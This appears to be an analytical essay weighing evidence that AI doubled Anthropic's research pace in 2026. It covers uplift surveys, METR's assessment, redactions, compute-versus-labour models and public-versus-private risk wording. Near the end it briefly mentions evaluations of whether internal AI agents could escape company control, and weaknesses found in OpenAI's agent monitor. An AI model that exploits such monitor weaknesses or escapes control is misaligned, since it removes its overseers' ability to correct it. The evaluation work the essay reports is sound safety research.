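In March 2026 Anthropic's research staff estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. In a Redwood Research article, Ryan Greenblatt objected that Anthropic hadn't made clear what it meant by productivity. A fourfold labour uplift would mean AI was as useful as letting everyone do everything four times faster, including thinking and sitting in meetings. Staff might instead have meant that the work they did that week would have taken four times as long without AI, which is a much weaker claim.

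Suppose a researcher using AI works 40 hours in a week. She spends 30 of them on important work that would have taken 50 hours without AI, and 10 on charts that would have taken 110. Without AI, all of this would have taken 160 hours, four times as long. But if the charts are worth only as much as 10 hours of her normal work, she has done 60 hours' worth of work in 40, and her uplift is 1.5.

Greenblatt's own guess for Anthropic that spring was about 1.55. He thought well-informed employees would also give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

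Greenblatt also disputed how Anthropic converted uplift into progress. In its system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its tests, the company estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take an uplift about ten times as large as it observed, or about 40-fold if "uplift" refers to the fourfold figure. Greenblatt thought about 5.3-fold would be enough, assuming that better algorithms account for two-thirds of progress and that labour matters slightly more to research than computing power does. He understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8-fold.

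The difference matters because a company that believes a dangerous acceleration requires an uplift of 40 will think it is far away when it may be close. Later evidence fits the lower conversions better. METR found by autumn that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and Anthropic's staff have not reported an uplift anywhere near 40.

In October, employees voting by emoji in informal Slack polls reported a speedup of about 12 times from the company's best internal model. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The polls were much more casual than the March survey, so they can't establish that the uplift tripled after it.

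Technical workers elsewhere describe slower change. Respondents to METR's spring survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected that to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's trial of programmers showed that people judge their own speedup badly, so neither these answers nor the Slack polls can show how quickly a company's research is moving.

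### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is stronger evidence because it starts from how quickly the models improved rather than how busy or fast the researchers felt. METR's team worked from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't try those models themselves.

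Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate covers only tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, so progress on open-ended work may have been slower.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR also had scores for unreleased models, which it dated from the day most employees could first use them. With those included, a lasting change of pace looks more plausible than a single jump. The scores of released models alone could be read as a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared, as Mowshowitz acknowledges.

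METR's 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The distance between two high scores on the index also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. If a different assumption stretched the top of the scale by a third, 1.9 would become 2.5 without any change in the models. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternatives METR tried, most of which fitted the data about equally well. The published index data alone can't rule out a very small acceleration.

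The comparison period matters too, because Anthropic progressed rather slowly for a while before late 2025. Suppose Anthropic gained 10 points a year then, the industry gained 14, and Anthropic now gains 19. Anthropic's pace would be 1.9 times its own earlier pace but only 1.4 times the industry's earlier pace. METR's estimate did fall to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its acceleration isn't real, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

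METR relied on more than the index, but readers can't see most of the rest. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures and the details of possible bottlenecks, but couldn't describe them. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR reached any conclusion about it.

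Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His agreement adds little support for those conclusions, since Anthropic supplied the data.

There are better reasons to trust METR. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR disclosed that Anthropic had offered one member of the team a job, which that person declined, and it had a colleague without this conflict review the person's work. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People are less likely to have talked themselves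 into a result they didn't expect. METR needs access to AI companies, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could reduce that access. This gives it a reason to go easy on Anthropic's secrecy, but no obvious reason to exaggerate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work.

### What caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. This estimate is much less certain than the acceleration itself, because it is subjective and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. METR is confident faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later.

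Interviewees gave different explanations for the speedup. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest reason. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI.

People also still direct the research that AI is speeding up, so AI isn't yet improving itself on its own. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions entirely by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

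### From a doubling to a tenfold uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. AI researchers mainly work on algorithms, so if training computation grows as before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because METR isn't certain how large the acceleration is or how much of it AI caused.

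If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally and computing power doesn't change, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the doubled pace for several months takes still more labour. Cotra estimates an uplift of roughly ten, as if Anthropic's researchers had ten days to work for every day that passed, but she calls this very uncertain.

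She then considers what happens if this speedup compounds. Researchers who are ten times as fast would soon produce a better AI, which would make them faster again. Extrapolating this naively gives superintelligence within a year.

Cotra notes that her estimate fits the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported in an emoji poll. This is weak support, because staff may have reported several times their actual speedup in March. Her calculation also squares the speedup of algorithms, which magnifies any error in the figure she starts from. The table shows the results of her first two steps for other values in METR's range, assuming that AI caused the whole acceleration and omitting her adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

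| Overall acceleration | Speedup of algorithms | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6 to 9 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

An acceleration of 1.4, METR's figure for all developers, would require about the uplift that Kwa calculated from Anthropic's code. An acceleration of 3 would require more uplift than even the Slack polls suggest. If the code counts are more reliable than the polls, then probably either the acceleration is below 2 or something besides AI labour contributed to it.

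### More computing power for research

Extra computing power for experiments could be that other contribution. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used to train models, but not in the computation used for research. On November 28, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this omission changes the answer.

When AI makes researchers more productive, each additional chip for experiments becomes more valuable, because the researchers have more ideas ready to test. A company that wants to make the best use of its money should then give them more chips. In the simplest version of Tadepalli's argument, if AI makes labour K times as productive, the company also increases research computing power K times. He uses Greenblatt's formula:

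speed of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

If labour and computing power both grow by a factor of K, progress speeds up by the same factor, with labour contributing 55% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) and computing power 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI, which attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI labour and 36% to computing power. The other 20% has some other cause.

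METR's interviews give his argument some support. Researchers described running many more experiments at once, and one said that ideas and computing power, rather than code, now limited the work.

However, Tadepalli had to infer how much research computing power grew, and he discusses several ways he could be wrong. Chips may get more expensive as a company takes more of them away from its customers. By his calculation, AI labour would account for 80% of the joint gain only if each doubling of research computing power made further chips about 2.5 times as expensive. Anthropic might also have been slow to move its chips, but it would need to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which he finds hard to believe of a company that thinks constantly about where its chips go.

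A stronger objection is that Tadepalli and METR may be answering different questions. Suppose AI makes labour 2.5 times as productive, and the company responds by moving enough chips to research to increase its computing power there 2.5 times, so that algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. Without the extra chips, the speedup would have been only about 1.7 times. But without AI, the company would have had no reason to move the chips, and there would have been no speedup. AI therefore caused the whole gain, even though extra labour supplied only 55% of it. METR's 80% could be right as an estimate of what AI caused, and Tadepalli could also be right about how much labour and computing power each contributed.

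The causes of the acceleration matter for forecasts. A company that uses 30% of its chips for research can double the number used for research once by moving chips from other work, but to double it again, it would have to buy more. If much of the past year's acceleration came from moving chips, it will be hard to repeat.

Tadepalli's argument also weakens the case for a tenfold uplift. Cotra assumed that research computing power grew no faster than before. If it rose as much as labour did, a labour uplift of only 2.5 to 3 times would explain the 2.5- to 3-fold speedup of algorithms, before any adjustment for ideas becoming harder to find. That is close to Kwa's estimate. It is also much easier to reconcile with the other evidence, such as the modest gains in finished software elsewhere, than a tenfold uplift is.

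### What Anthropic told the public and what it told METR

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it assesses, among other dangers, whether its models could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed what the company wrote on this subject in February and August 2026.

In February Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed too few staff, given them answer choices that were too coarse, and counted one missing response as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could create danger by speeding up research substantially, well before automating it completely. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone.

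METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's February argument also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public couldn't see. Someone who read only Anthropic's report could not have known how weak the staff survey was, which made METR's review more valuable.

By August the company was less confident. It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but its best tests had become too easy for its models, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

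METR received a more detailed private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in that version. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

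The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2, and could not have known that Anthropic thought it might already have passed 2. This mattered because a doubling was the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

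In the first week of November, less than three months after the public report, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra notes, and on November 10 it amended this to "have met". In the meantime, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speedup at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz. A careful reader of Anthropic's public documents could have seen that AI was speeding up research, but not how close the company thought it was to the threshold. Outsiders who estimate a company's progress from its publications should therefore allow for a delay of at least a few months.

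### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Outsiders know much less about research at the other leading companies. OpenAI's published figures, such as the 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday, measure how much the company uses AI but not how much faster its models improve as a result.

Independent evaluators working with these companies have studied safety more than research speed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on whether AI agents working inside the companies could escape the companies' control. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its agents, and found weaknesses in it. Since evaluators have gained access to several companies, a study of research speed like the one at Anthropic should be possible elsewhere.

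In October 2026, TIME covered a report on how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are working towards AI that improves itself. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, presents the report as a rare look at a secretive effort. The companies' efforts are important for judging their intentions, but a company can work hard at automating research without speeding it up much.

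METR's estimate for all developers is the best available hint about the rest of the industry. At face value, an acceleration of 1.4 with Anthropic's models included suggests that Anthropic's rivals sped up less than it did. AI may help them less, or they may have already been moving faster in 2024 and 2025 and had less room to improve. OpenAI's best public model roughly ties Anthropic's on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so if Anthropic's research is more automated, that hasn't yet given it a clear lead in public models.

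### Whether the loop sustains itself

Anthropic's evidence makes it likely that AI now speeds up the development of better AI. It is much weaker evidence that this feedback loop could sustain itself without ever-faster growth in staff and chips.

A pace that doubled and then held steady could have several explanations. AI might have given researchers a single large boost. Cotra reasons that AI's help might instead be growing continuously but only offsetting the effect of new ideas getting harder to find, in which case a little more help could accelerate progress further. Additional chips might also account for part of the speedup that she credits to AI labour. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the acceleration could end even without a bottleneck if AI's help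 grew too slowly.

Benjamin Todd has extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does. Mowshowitz reports that, if the trend continues, Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This is evidence for the self-improvement claim, but the figures measure AI's share of the work rather than how much it speeds up research. AI could take over the easiest 90% of research while progress was still limited by how fast people did the rest.

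Repeating METR's index measurement in six months probably wouldn't settle the question. The interval for a full year of data runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a rise from 2 to 2.5 could easily be noise. Good tests are also getting scarce. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

The most useful disclosure would be how much computing power Anthropic used for research in each quarter since early 2025. In September Anthropic published a snapshot of how it divides its computing power, which doesn't show growth. If research computing power grew no faster in 2026 than in 2025, Tadepalli's explanation fails and the labour uplift must be large. If its growth sped up as much as labour did, Anthropic's researchers are probably much less than ten times as fast.

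Anthropic could also report how its researchers divide their time. In Kwa's calculation, researchers who spend only 17% of their time coding are limited by something that code can't replace, so further improvements in coding agents would help them little. If they spend 83% of their time coding, code can replace much of their other work, and better coding agents would keep speeding them up.

Staff surveys would be more informative if companies published the exact question and how long respondents spent answering it. Greenblatt would like a third party to run the surveys, and is most interested in answers from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift. METR would learn even more if Anthropic randomly assigned teams either its newest model or the previous one, then compared their results after three months.

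Anthropic objects that publishing such data could help other developers go faster. Waiting six months before publishing would answer much of this objection, since old figures are less useful to rivals. Anthropic could also give the full data to the government in confidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the data.

If such data showed algorithmic efficiency growing faster each quarter while staff and research chips kept growing at their earlier rates, that would be strong evidence of a self-sustaining loop. If efficiency growth sped up only when growth in research chips did, progress would slow again once Anthropic had no more chips to move to research.
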